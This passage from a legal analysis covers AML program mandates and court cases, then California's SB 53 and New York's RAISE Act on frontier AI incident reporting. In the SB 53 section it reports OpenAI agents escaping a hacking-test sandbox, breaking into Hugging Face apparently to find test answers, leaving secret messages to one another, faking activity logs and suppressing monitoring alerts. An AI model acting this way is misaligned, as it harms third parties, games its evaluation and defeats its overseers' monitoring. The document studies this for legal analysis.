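This distinction would affect enforcement. A regulator could still act against any failure to establish a program. But if a bank had designed its program properly and carried it out badly, only a "significant or systemic" failure would justify a major supervisory or enforcement action. Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) lists some of FinCEN's examples of material failures, such as controls that staff repeatedly fail to carry out because they lack resources. Regulators using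 authority delegated by FinCEN would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice and consider its views before taking a significant supervisory action.

The protection may be smaller than it looks. FinCEN also proposes to treat a failure to update a program after a significant change in risk as a failure to establish one, so an examiner could often describe the same lapse either way. The higher threshold is hard to reconcile with Congress's instruction to issue an order when a bank leaves a reported problem uncorrected. A regulation cannot repeal that instruction, although regulators have some discretion over which criticisms count as problems.

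FinCEN's proposal would make testing stricter by generally barring the compliance officer, and anyone who reports to that officer, from serving as the independent tester, according to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026).

The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking regulators' companion proposal in April but issued its own on July 7, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). FinCEN had apparently not adopted a final rule by the end of November 2026. Enforcement continued, and in August FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations of the Act, its largest penalty against a securities broker.

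### California Pacific Bank and the vagueness claim

California Pacific Bank, a very small bank, brought the best-developed constitutional challenge to a program mandate. In 2012 it had fewer than fifteen employees, about 200 customers, and two offices, in San Francisco and Fremont. Many of the customers were importers and exporters or lived abroad, which made the bank riskier than its size suggested.

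An examiner from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) had found the program satisfactory in 2010 but listed several things that "must be corrected". The examiner wanted the bank to monitor some customers' activity over at least three months, instead of relying on daily reports, and to treat new customers with high activity as high risk, and management agreed.

At least four people held the compliance job in 2011. The last was Alan Chi, the chief executive's son, who had no training in the Act when he took over. He changed the scoring form to automatically deduct twelve risk points for customers the bank already knew. The bank's own auditor, Joan Vivaldo, warned him that this "could turn around and bite them someday". He revised the form again, but she still thought almost no account would score as medium or high risk.

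The examiner returned in December 2012 and found fault with all four pillars, as the Ninth Circuit's *California Pacific Bank v. FDIC* (2018) recounts:

| Pillar | What the bank had done | The FDIC's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Reviewed daily reports and lowered risk scores | It ignored the 2010 instructions, and 16 of 24 deposit files sampled were incomplete |
| Independent testing | Used Vivaldo as auditor | Her 2012 report missed known problems, and she had written the policy manual she was testing |
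| Compliance officer | Gave Chi the job along with five other senior roles | He lacked the training, time and independence |
| Training | Gave presentations and quizzes, and expected staff to attend a webinar | It did not fit the material to each employee's job |

Chi testified that he kept his assessments from customer visits "in my head". The bank also filed no suspicious activity reports on several customers who were under FBI investigation for economic espionage. Chi thought a Justice Department letter about the secrecy of a grand jury subpoena prohibited such reports, though by his own account an agent had told him only not to mention the subpoena.

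The bank refused to sign a consent order. After a four-day hearing, an administrative law judge ruled against the bank, and the FDIC's board ordered it to fix its program. The bank then asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the order, arguing in part that the rules were too vague to tell it what to do.

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it does not give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids. Courts apply this test more leniently to economic regulation, since a business can ask the agency what a rule means, and to rules aimed at people with specialized knowledge. The four-pillar rule is very general. For example, it requires a "system of internal controls" without specifying any control. But the court held that the FFIEC Manual supplied the missing detail even though it lacked the force of law. California Pacific had fair notice of the manual's contents, because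 the bank had copies and had incorporated parts of it into its own policy manual.

The ruling is persuasive on these facts. An examiner had told the bank what to change, its auditor had repeated the warning, and Chi had done the opposite. A bank would have a stronger complaint if it had followed the Manual in good faith and an examiner then disagreed with its approach. Even the FDIC examiner and her supervisor at first disagreed about whether the espionage customers required a SAR. The supervisor changed his mind after finding large, round-dollar transfers that looked like an attempt to disguise the money's path.

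The court also deferred to the Manual when it reviewed the FDIC's findings, because it considered the four-pillar rule ambiguous. The bank got its notice from the Manual, which regulators can rewrite without the public comment that a regulation requires. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court narrowed such deference and told judges to try harder to interpret a regulation themselves before deferring. *Kisor* weakens the court's reliance on the Manual to review the findings more than it weakens the vagueness ruling, which concerned what the bank knew.

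The bank's other constitutional claim was that biased examiners had decided the result in advance. The court answered that examiners gather facts and need not be neutral, provided they have no personal or financial stake in the outcome. The bank had been able to cross-examine them at a hearing, which the court found the judge had conducted fairly.

### A compliance officer's own money

Institutions pay most of the penalties for weak programs, but employees can be liable too. Thomas Haider was the chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a money transfer company whose agents had helped swindlers collect payments from their victims. FinCEN accused him of failing to cut off outlets he had reason to suspect and of failing to ensure that the staff who filed SARs received information held by MoneyGram's fraud department. In December 2014, it assessed a $1 million penalty against him.

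The penalty could have been much larger. Courthouse News reports that the law allowed $25,000 for each day of program violations and $25,000 for each of more than 40 late or missing reports. FinCEN based its decision on conduct from November 15, 2007, to May 23, 2008. At the daily rate, the penalty for that period alone would have been about $4.8 million.

Haider's main defense, in *Defendant Thomas E. Haider's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2015), was that the statute allowed a penalty for an inadequate program only against an entity. Section 5318(h) places the duty to have a program on financial institutions. But Judge David Doty looked to the Act's penalty provision, which also covers a "partner, director, officer, or employee" who willfully violates the law, according to WilmerHale's *AML Litigation and Individual Liability* (2016). On January 8, 2016, he refused to dismiss the case,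 *U.S. Department of the Treasury v. Haider*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

Under the theory he accepted, a compliance officer can be liable for failing to prevent the institution's willful violations, as Crowell & Moring's *Former Chief Compliance Officer Can Be Held Personally Liable for AML Violations* (2016) explains. This puts the officer in a difficult position if executives refuse to give her enough staff. The willfulness requirement offers some protection, though courts in civil cases often read "willful" to include recklessness.

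Haider settled for $250,000 in 2017, before a trial could test the theory, and accepted a three-year ban on compliance work for money transmitters. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) predicted that the amount would frighten compliance officers everywhere. The case is weak support for the view that the Constitution permits personal penalties of this kind, because it yielded only a trial judge's decision to let a claim proceed, based mainly on the text of a statute.

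### Who decides the penalty after *Jarkesy*

The Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) may change how the government collects these penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission had accused a hedge fund manager of fraud, tried him before its own administrative law judge and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Court held, six to three, that he was entitled to a jury under the Seventh Amendment, which preserves jury trials in the kinds of suits that common-law courts decided. The majority gave most weight to the penalty's purpose, which was to punish and deter, and also found that the charges closely resembled common-law fraud.

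*Jarkesy* affects penalties for program violations differently depending on how the government pursues them. Criminal defendants already have a right to a jury. FinCEN assesses civil penalties itself, but if the person refuses to pay, the government has to sue, as it did with Haider. A jury could then decide whether the defendant broke the law. The government would have trouble only if it asked the court to accept FinCEN's findings without a new trial. A judge may still be able to set the amount of the penalty, since the Supreme Court allowed that in *Tull v. United States* (1987), a Clean Water Act case.

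The banking regulators are more vulnerable to a challenge under *Jarkesy* because they can impose money penalties after a hearing before an administrative law judge. An appeals court then reviews the record without a jury, much as in Jarkesy's case. Their best answer is that failing to run an AML program resembles no common-law wrong. In *Jarkesy*, the Court distinguished *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (1977), which had let an agency impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules, partly because Congress had not borrowed those rules from the common law. A duty to train tellers looks more like a safety rule than a ban on fraud. A challenger would reply that the penalty is still meant to punish.

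Even if that challenger won completely, the duty to maintain a program would remain. *Jarkesy* concerns who may find the facts before a penalty is imposed, so it would not have helped California Pacific, which received an order to improve its program rather than a penalty.

### No First Amendment ruling

No court appears to have decided whether an AML program mandate violates the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit remarked that the rules "threaten no constitutionally protected rights", but California Pacific had made no speech claim, so the remark is not a ruling on one. The remark also matters to the vagueness holding, because courts demand more precision from laws that affect speech. If a litigant showed that a program rule affects speech, the court would apply a stricter vagueness test.

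Most of the duty seems to regulate conduct, such as appointing an officer, training employees and testing software. In *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a requirement does not become a speech regulation merely because people need words to comply with it. A bank must write down its procedures, but it does not have to publish them or endorse a message.

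The risk assessment is the most likely target of a constitutional challenge. FinCEN's 2026 proposal would require every covered institution to "identify, assess, and document" its risks, so each would have to put its own judgment in writing for examiners to criticize. An examiner who makes a bank change a rating from "low" to "high", as happened in substance at California Pacific, is dictating that judgment. The government could reply that the document is a tool for running the bank, like an engineer's calculation, and that a rating matters because it determines how closely the bank watches an account. That reply seems right for a bank's internal ratings, but it would be weaker if the government required the bank to publish them.

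Banks also have practical reasons not to sue. They need a charter to operate and deposit insurance to compete, and the agencies that control these also approve their mergers and branches. Supervision is largely confidential, so a bank can fix a problem quietly, while a lawsuit would reveal it to customers and investors. *Ninth Circuit Rejects Challenges to a Cease-and-Desist Order Imposed by the FDIC*, a commentary hosted by New York University, calls *California Pacific* a "rare challenge". Large banks may also see some benefit in rules that they can afford more easily than their smaller rivals can.

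None of these reasons depends on the mandate being constitutional. A holding binds lower courts because judges heard both sides and gave reasons that later judges can apply or distinguish. Nearly forty years without a First Amendment challenge have produced no such reasoning. Long practice does carry some weight. In *Walz v. Tax Commission* (1970), the Court upheld property tax exemptions for churches and treated their long history as a reason for caution, though it said that nobody gains a right to violate the Constitution by doing so for years. But those exemptions dated from the founding era, while program mandates date from 1987 and have applied mostly to businesses with strong incentives to avoid conflict with their regulators.

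### What programs cost and whether they work

In 1974 the Court's only evidence of compliance costs was what one very large bank had spent on microfilming in 1971. The evidence is now better but still thin. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that complying with the Act had cost each of eleven banks between about $14,000 and $21 million in 2018. The three smallest banks spent about 2% of their operating expenses on compliance, and the three largest spent less than 1%. These figures cover reporting and recordkeeping as well as the anti-money-laundering program, and eleven banks cannot represent the whole industry. Still, they suggest that the burden is heaviest for small banks but not ruinous.

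Industry totals are much larger and come from groups with an interest in how large the figures are. The 19 institutions in the Bank Policy Institute's 2018 report said they had spent about $2.4 billion in a year and employed 14,000 people on this work. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products, put the annual cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in 2024. That figure comes from a survey and covers more than American AML programs.

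The mandates also burden customers. In a 2018 report, GAO estimated that about 80% of banks near the southwestern border had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. Some of the customers who lost accounts were no doubt criminals, but others probably ran cash businesses that cost more to monitor than they earned the bank.

Nobody has a good measure of how much laundering the programs prevent. In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies in GAO's 2020 report, more than 72% of personnel reported using Bank Secrecy Act reports in their investigations between 2015 and 2018. This is fairly good evidence that the reports are useful, but investigators may consult a report about someone they would have caught anyway. Members of the Bank Policy Institute reported that a median of 4% of their suspicious activity reports brought a follow-up from law enforcement. This figure undercounts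 the benefit, because an agent can use a report without contacting the bank.

In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that anti-money-laundering policies worldwide intercept less than 0.1% of criminal money and cost banks and other businesses more than a hundred times what governments recover. His figures depend on rough estimates of how much criminal money exists, and they don't count crimes that people never attempted because the proceeds would have been too hard to move.

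In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts modeled how stricter enforcement can make reporting worse. In his model, banks face heavy fines for missing a launderer but lose little by reporting an innocent customer, so they report almost everyone and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. He proposed smaller fines for failing to report and a fee for each report. The 2026 proposal shares some of that logic, since it would punish banks less readily for minor lapses in the hope of getting more useful reports.

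Prosecutors found that one launderer favored TD Bank because its policies were the most permissive he had encountered, which implies that stronger programs had made other banks harder to use. This case does not show that those programs reduced laundering overall, since he took his cash to TD instead.

How much this uncertainty matters in court depends on the constitutional test. Under the 1974 due process standard, Congress needed only a sufficient connection between the duty and the problem, and the GAO survey alone would probably show one. A judge applying exacting scrutiny, as the Court did to California's demand for donor lists in *Bonta*, would want to know how often the information led to a case. The government has the records to answer this, but in 2022 GAO concluded that the Justice Department still needed better statistics on how agencies used the reports.

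## Reporting duties on frontier AI developers

Since January 1, 2026, California has required companies that train the most capable AI models to report certain dangerous incidents to the state. New York will do the same from January 1, 2027. Unlike the Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks report on their customers, these laws make developers report only on their own models. Several proposals would make developers report on their customers as well. A company has few constitutional grounds for refusing to report on itself, but a report about a customer also affects the customer's rights.

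### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known as SB 53. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

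Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

- Stolen or altered weights: someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
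- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

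If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be a police force instead of Cal OES. The ordinary report is short, giving the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Developers file through a portal, also open to the public, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

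Large frontier developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries give the state some information before anything has gone wrong.

The attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause does not cover them, so they face no fine under the Act for failing to report.

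### New York's shorter deadline

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. According to Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul approved it on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists the same four kinds of incident, and IRMI lists the same four items for a report's contents.

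| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives reports | Cal OES, or another suitable authority for imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
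| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for some employees | None in the Act |

The penalty figures for New York come from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the law lacks whistleblower protection.

The gap between the deadlines may be smaller than it looks. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says the 72 hours run from "determining that an incident occurred", while California's 15 days run from discovery. If the final New York text works this way, a company that takes three weeks to decide whether an event qualifies might miss California's deadline but still meet New York's.

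New York also put its new office in the department that regulates state-chartered banks, which has experience with confidential reports from companies. Developers must register with the office and pay fees toward its costs. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, large, privately held developers must also name any entity that owns 5% or more of them, a requirement similar to the Corporate Transparency Act's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

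### Federal reporting

No federal law appears to require AI developers to report safety incidents. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about military supply. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule.

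In a December 2025 order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The major developers have since signed a nonbinding agreement organized by the White House, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

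Both states have prepared for a federal rule. Cal OES may designate a federal standard that is at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that follows the designated standard then satisfies SB 53, even if that standard requires no report to California. New York's office can also approve federal alternatives.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they gained it through an unknown flaw in an internal service and then attacked Hugging Face, apparently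 to look for the test's answers.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents from July 9 to 13. The agents opened five customer datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to the complaint California later filed.

Under SB 53, the stolen-weights and loss-of-control categories don't apply, because both require death or bodily injury and nobody has reported any. The catastrophic-harm category probably doesn't apply either. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded OpenAI's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition, but on the natural reading, a catastrophic risk "materializes" only when the harm reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion. Reading the definition to cover smaller harm because the conduct could easily have ended in catastrophe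 would stretch it a long way.

The deception category is the closest fit. According to Mission Local's account of an independent report by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense and would probably hinder monitoring.

California's AI law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's own controls. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying the statute "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to elicit hacking, and KQED notes that nobody told the models to leave the test environment or attack another company.

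Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who objects to calling the models "rogue" because they were doing a task OpenAI had set them with access it had given them. She may be right about the cause, but under the statute it doesn't matter why a model deceived its developer. A false log entry misleads its readers even if a badly designed reward produced it.

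It is less clear whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The harm was small, but hundreds of agents had cooperated to break into another company without being instructed to, and OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". The statute sets neither a baseline for comparing the risk nor a threshold for a material increase.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His statement is evidence of how the state interprets its law, but he spoke about two weeks before METR published its findings on the secret messages and faked logs. Also, the attorney general enforces the reporting duty, and a court would make the final decision. On the facts now public, the incident was at least arguably reportable, and a cautious lawyer would have advised OpenAI to file.

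The deadline is also uncertain. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company connected its agents to the attack on July 20, which would put the 15-day deadline at August 4. If OpenAI discovered the deception only later, while going through the logs, the 15 days arguably started then. It published its report on August 26, so the deadline would have been September 10 at the latest. The state might argue for an earlier start because OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. That activity could not have alerted the company to a July intrusion, but it might have been a separate incident. The 24-hour deadline applied only if someone's life or safety was in imminent danger. If New York's law had been in force and the reporting period had started on July 20, the deadline there would have been July 23.

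The definition's exception for evaluations could not cover a later incident on September 20, when an OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions during a training run. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If an agent did this deceptively during ordinary work, whether the incident met the definition would depend only on the question of catastrophic risk.

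California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, with a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It mentions no claim for failing to file an SB 53 report. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. The allegations are unproven, but if the figure is right, California learned more from investigating one company than it was likely to learn from reports under SB 53.

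OpenAI has asked California to broaden the law. In August it proposed requiring developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Hugging Face intrusion closely fits that description.

### Self-reports and the 1974 reasoning

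A developer that challenged SB 53's incident-reporting requirement under the Fourth Amendment would probably lose under the *Morton Salt* test of authority, definiteness and relevance.

FinCEN lost the border and real estate cases after imposing duties that Congress had not clearly authorized. California's reporting duty is clearly authorized, because the legislature wrote it into the statute. New York is more vulnerable to that kind of challenge, because its new office can write rules and might demand more than the RAISE Act allows.

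The information is also relevant to public safety. SB 53 fits *Morton Salt* better than the Bank Secrecy Act does, because AI developers report on their own conduct, as the salt companies did, while banks report on their customers' transactions.

A developer's best argument against SB 53 is that part of its reporting duty is too vague. A bank can tell whether a transaction exceeds $10,000, and a developer can tell whether someone died, but a developer can be much less sure whether a model's deception has demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. In *California Pacific*, the Ninth Circuit upheld a very general banking rule because a detailed manual explained it. SB 53 has no such manual. It lets Cal OES designate federal standards but gives the agency no express power to define an incident more precisely, and the Department of Technology's yearly review of definitions does not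 cover that term. A court would still be unlikely to strike down the whole duty, since most of it is clear and developers are specialists, but it might refuse to uphold a $1 million penalty against a company that had made a reasonable judgment about an unclear event.

Developers cannot refuse to report on Fifth Amendment grounds, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. This matters more for AI incidents than for most bank reports, since an unauthorized intrusion may itself be a crime. An employee who keeps the company's records has little protection either. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a custodian of corporate records could not refuse to hand them over, even if doing so would incriminate him personally.

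Justice Powell's concern about intrusive reports hardly applies when a company describes a failed test, but it could apply if the incident involved a customer. A report that a model had helped someone design a pathogen might quote that person's conversation or name them, so the developer would be reporting on a user as well as on itself.

### Identifying the customers of computing providers

The proposals most like banking rules concern companies that rent out computing power. In 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer scheme for these providers, modeled on the checks banks run when they open an account. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department has apparently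 never finalized the rule.

The bank cases support much of this. A cloud provider is a party to the rental and already records who paid and how much computing time they used. Under *Miller*, a customer has no protected interest in ordinary records of that kind. A threshold based on computing power would also work much like the $10,000 line, because it would single out unusually large transactions. Foreign customers abroad would have an even weaker claim, since the Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreign national's property in Mexico from a search by US agents.

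A duty to find out what a customer is training would be harder to defend. Providers know how many chips a customer has rented but often not what runs on them, and many customers pay for that privacy. A rule that made a provider inspect a customer's code or data would go well beyond records of transactions between the two, and *Miller* would support it much less.

### Reporting dangerous users to the police

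After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in 2025 but had not contacted the police because it saw no imminent and credible threat. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report violent activity on the service, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

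The US Constitution does not govern that lawsuit, but a similar duty in the United States would raise all the questions the Court avoided in 1974. Federal law lets online communication services disclose a customer's messages to the authorities when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but generally does not require them to report anything except child sexual abuse material.

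A chatbot conversation resembles a deposit slip in that the customer gives it to a company that will process it. The government could add that a chatbot company is the intended recipient of the customer's message, while an email provider only carries a message to somebody else. That distinction weakens the comparison with *United States v. Warshak* (2010), in which the Sixth Circuit held that the government needs a warrant to obtain the contents of a customer's email from his provider.

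The differences still seem more important. In *Miller*, the Court described checks as "not confidential communications" but instruments for use in commerce. People ask chatbots about illnesses, marriages, religious doubts and legal trouble, often in more detail than they would give a friend. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both gave weight to how much a record reveals. Under Justice Gorsuch's property approach, a user could also argue that conversations she wrote and can delete are her own papers. A court would probably protect the content of chats while applying *Miller* to account names and payment records, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

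If the Fourth Amendment protects chats, *Miller* would no longer defeat the user's claim at the outset, so it would matter much more whether the developer is acting for the government. Many developers already scan conversations for abuse to protect their business. A law that only required them to report what they found would probably leave them private actors, but a law that ordered them to scan would be much more vulnerable to challenge. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 avoids this problem because the company would be monitoring its own models before release, when no customers are using them.

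Whether an employee reads a conversation before the developer reports it could also affect whether police need a warrant to open it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that investigators needed a warrant to open images that Google had reported automatically without any employee looking at them. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. If software flagged a conversation and sent it to the police unread, a defendant in California could argue that the police needed a warrant to read it.

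Whether such a law would pass Powell's limit depends on how much it covered. A duty to report a specific, credible threat to kill someone would resemble rules that already apply to psychotherapists in some states, and would reveal little about anyone else. A broader duty to report "suspicious" conversations, with no judge involved and a database for agencies to search, would expose the activities, associations and beliefs that concerned Powell. Companies would also end up reporting many novelists, worried parents and people who make dark jokes. If the law penalized only failures to report, companies would have the same incentive as banks to report too much.

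### Facts, opinions and *X Corp. v. Bonta*

A developer that loses under the Fourth and Fifth Amendments could still argue that the state is compelling it to speak. No one made that argument in *Shultz* (1974), so recent Ninth Circuit cases are a better guide to it.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the social media company X challenged a California law that required large platforms to send the attorney general reports about their content rules for publication. X objected to the provisions that made a platform say whether and how it defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and give statistics on how it had enforced those rules. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny because the reports were not commercial speech, and held that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. It reasoned that a company that defines hate speech takes a position on a contested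 political question, even if it is describing its own policy. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the provisions.

Three weeks before deciding *X Corp.*, the same court ruled in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) on a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The businesses had to give the assessments to the state on request, and the state had to keep them confidential. The court held that the First Amendment applied despite this confidentiality, because the law still forced companies to form and record an opinion. This ruling is a greater threat to AI reporting duties than *X Corp.*, because it means a state cannot defend a compelled opinion merely by keeping it private.

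Courts have been more willing to uphold laws that require companies to report on their own commercial conduct. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to tell the state about large price increases and the factors behind them. It treated the reports as commercial speech and did not apply strict scrutiny. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell.

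Most of an SB 53 incident report is on the safe side of this line, because the date, a plain description and whether the model was in internal use are facts about the developer's own product. The "reasons the incident qualifies" come closer to opinion. The reason is obvious when someone has died, but a developer reporting deception has to say that its model demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe, and people disagree sharply about such risks. When California was debating its earlier AI safety bill, some technology executives dismissed the idea behind it as science fiction.

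Disagreement alone should not trigger strict scrutiny, though. Engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, yet a state may surely require its builder to report cracks. In *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*, the reports also pressured companies to suppress their users' lawful speech. A report that an agent broke out of a test environment does not create that pressure. The part of SB 53 most open to this objection concerns expert-level help with weapons, because the danger there comes from what a model tells people. Even that part excludes information already available elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

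The periodic summaries of internal risk are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than incident reports because they consist mainly of judgments. A developer would have its strongest case if the state rejected a summary for expressing too little concern. As written, the law requires only a summary of "any assessment", so the company reports, in its own terms, conclusions it has already reached. California could reduce the legal risk further by asking what tests the developer ran and what happened, and leaving the interpretation to Cal OES.

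Duties to report on users would be the hardest to defend as speech regulation. A law that made a developer describe a user as dangerous would require it to give an opinion based on what the user had said. But states have for decades required teachers and doctors to report suspected child abuse, which also takes judgment. A duty to report only specific threats would be the most likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

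### Confidential reports and free speakers

California keeps AI reports confidential but lets the company that files them discuss them. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal risk summaries and covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. Only staff who need to know may see the internal risk summaries. The state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report with anonymized totals.

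Unlike a bank that files a SAR, a developer can publish its SB 53 report on the day it files it. SB 53 therefore avoids the First Amendment problem created by the ban on disclosing SARs. The reasons for silencing banks are also weaker for AI developers, because the subject of an AI report is usually a model in the developer's own data center, not a suspect who might flee. Those reasons would apply to a law requiring reports about users, and legislators might then be tempted to copy the SAR ban.

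Confidentiality makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the law works. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Bank reports are confidential too, but FinCEN at least publishes how many it receives.

Employees are supposed to provide a partial check. SB 53 protects certain workers from retaliation if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The clause does not mention the press, and it covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes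 that this excludes contractors, consultants, outside auditors and most other staff. State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted the narrower wording in the final weeks before it passed, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

An engineer who notices faked logs while working on something else might therefore fall outside the new protection. California's general whistleblower statute would still cover her if she reported a suspected violation of law, but some alarming incidents are legal. She would still be in a far better position than a bank employee who wanted to reveal a SAR, because SB 53 does not make it a crime for her to speak. Her employer might, however, fire her or sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

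## Safety program and audit duties on frontier AI developers

California requires large frontier developers to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and from 2028 Illinois will also make developers hire an outside auditor every year. These duties resemble a bank's anti-money-laundering program in most respects, but banks do not have to publish their programs. The publication requirement gives developers a stronger First Amendment argument than a bank would have.

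### What the statutes require

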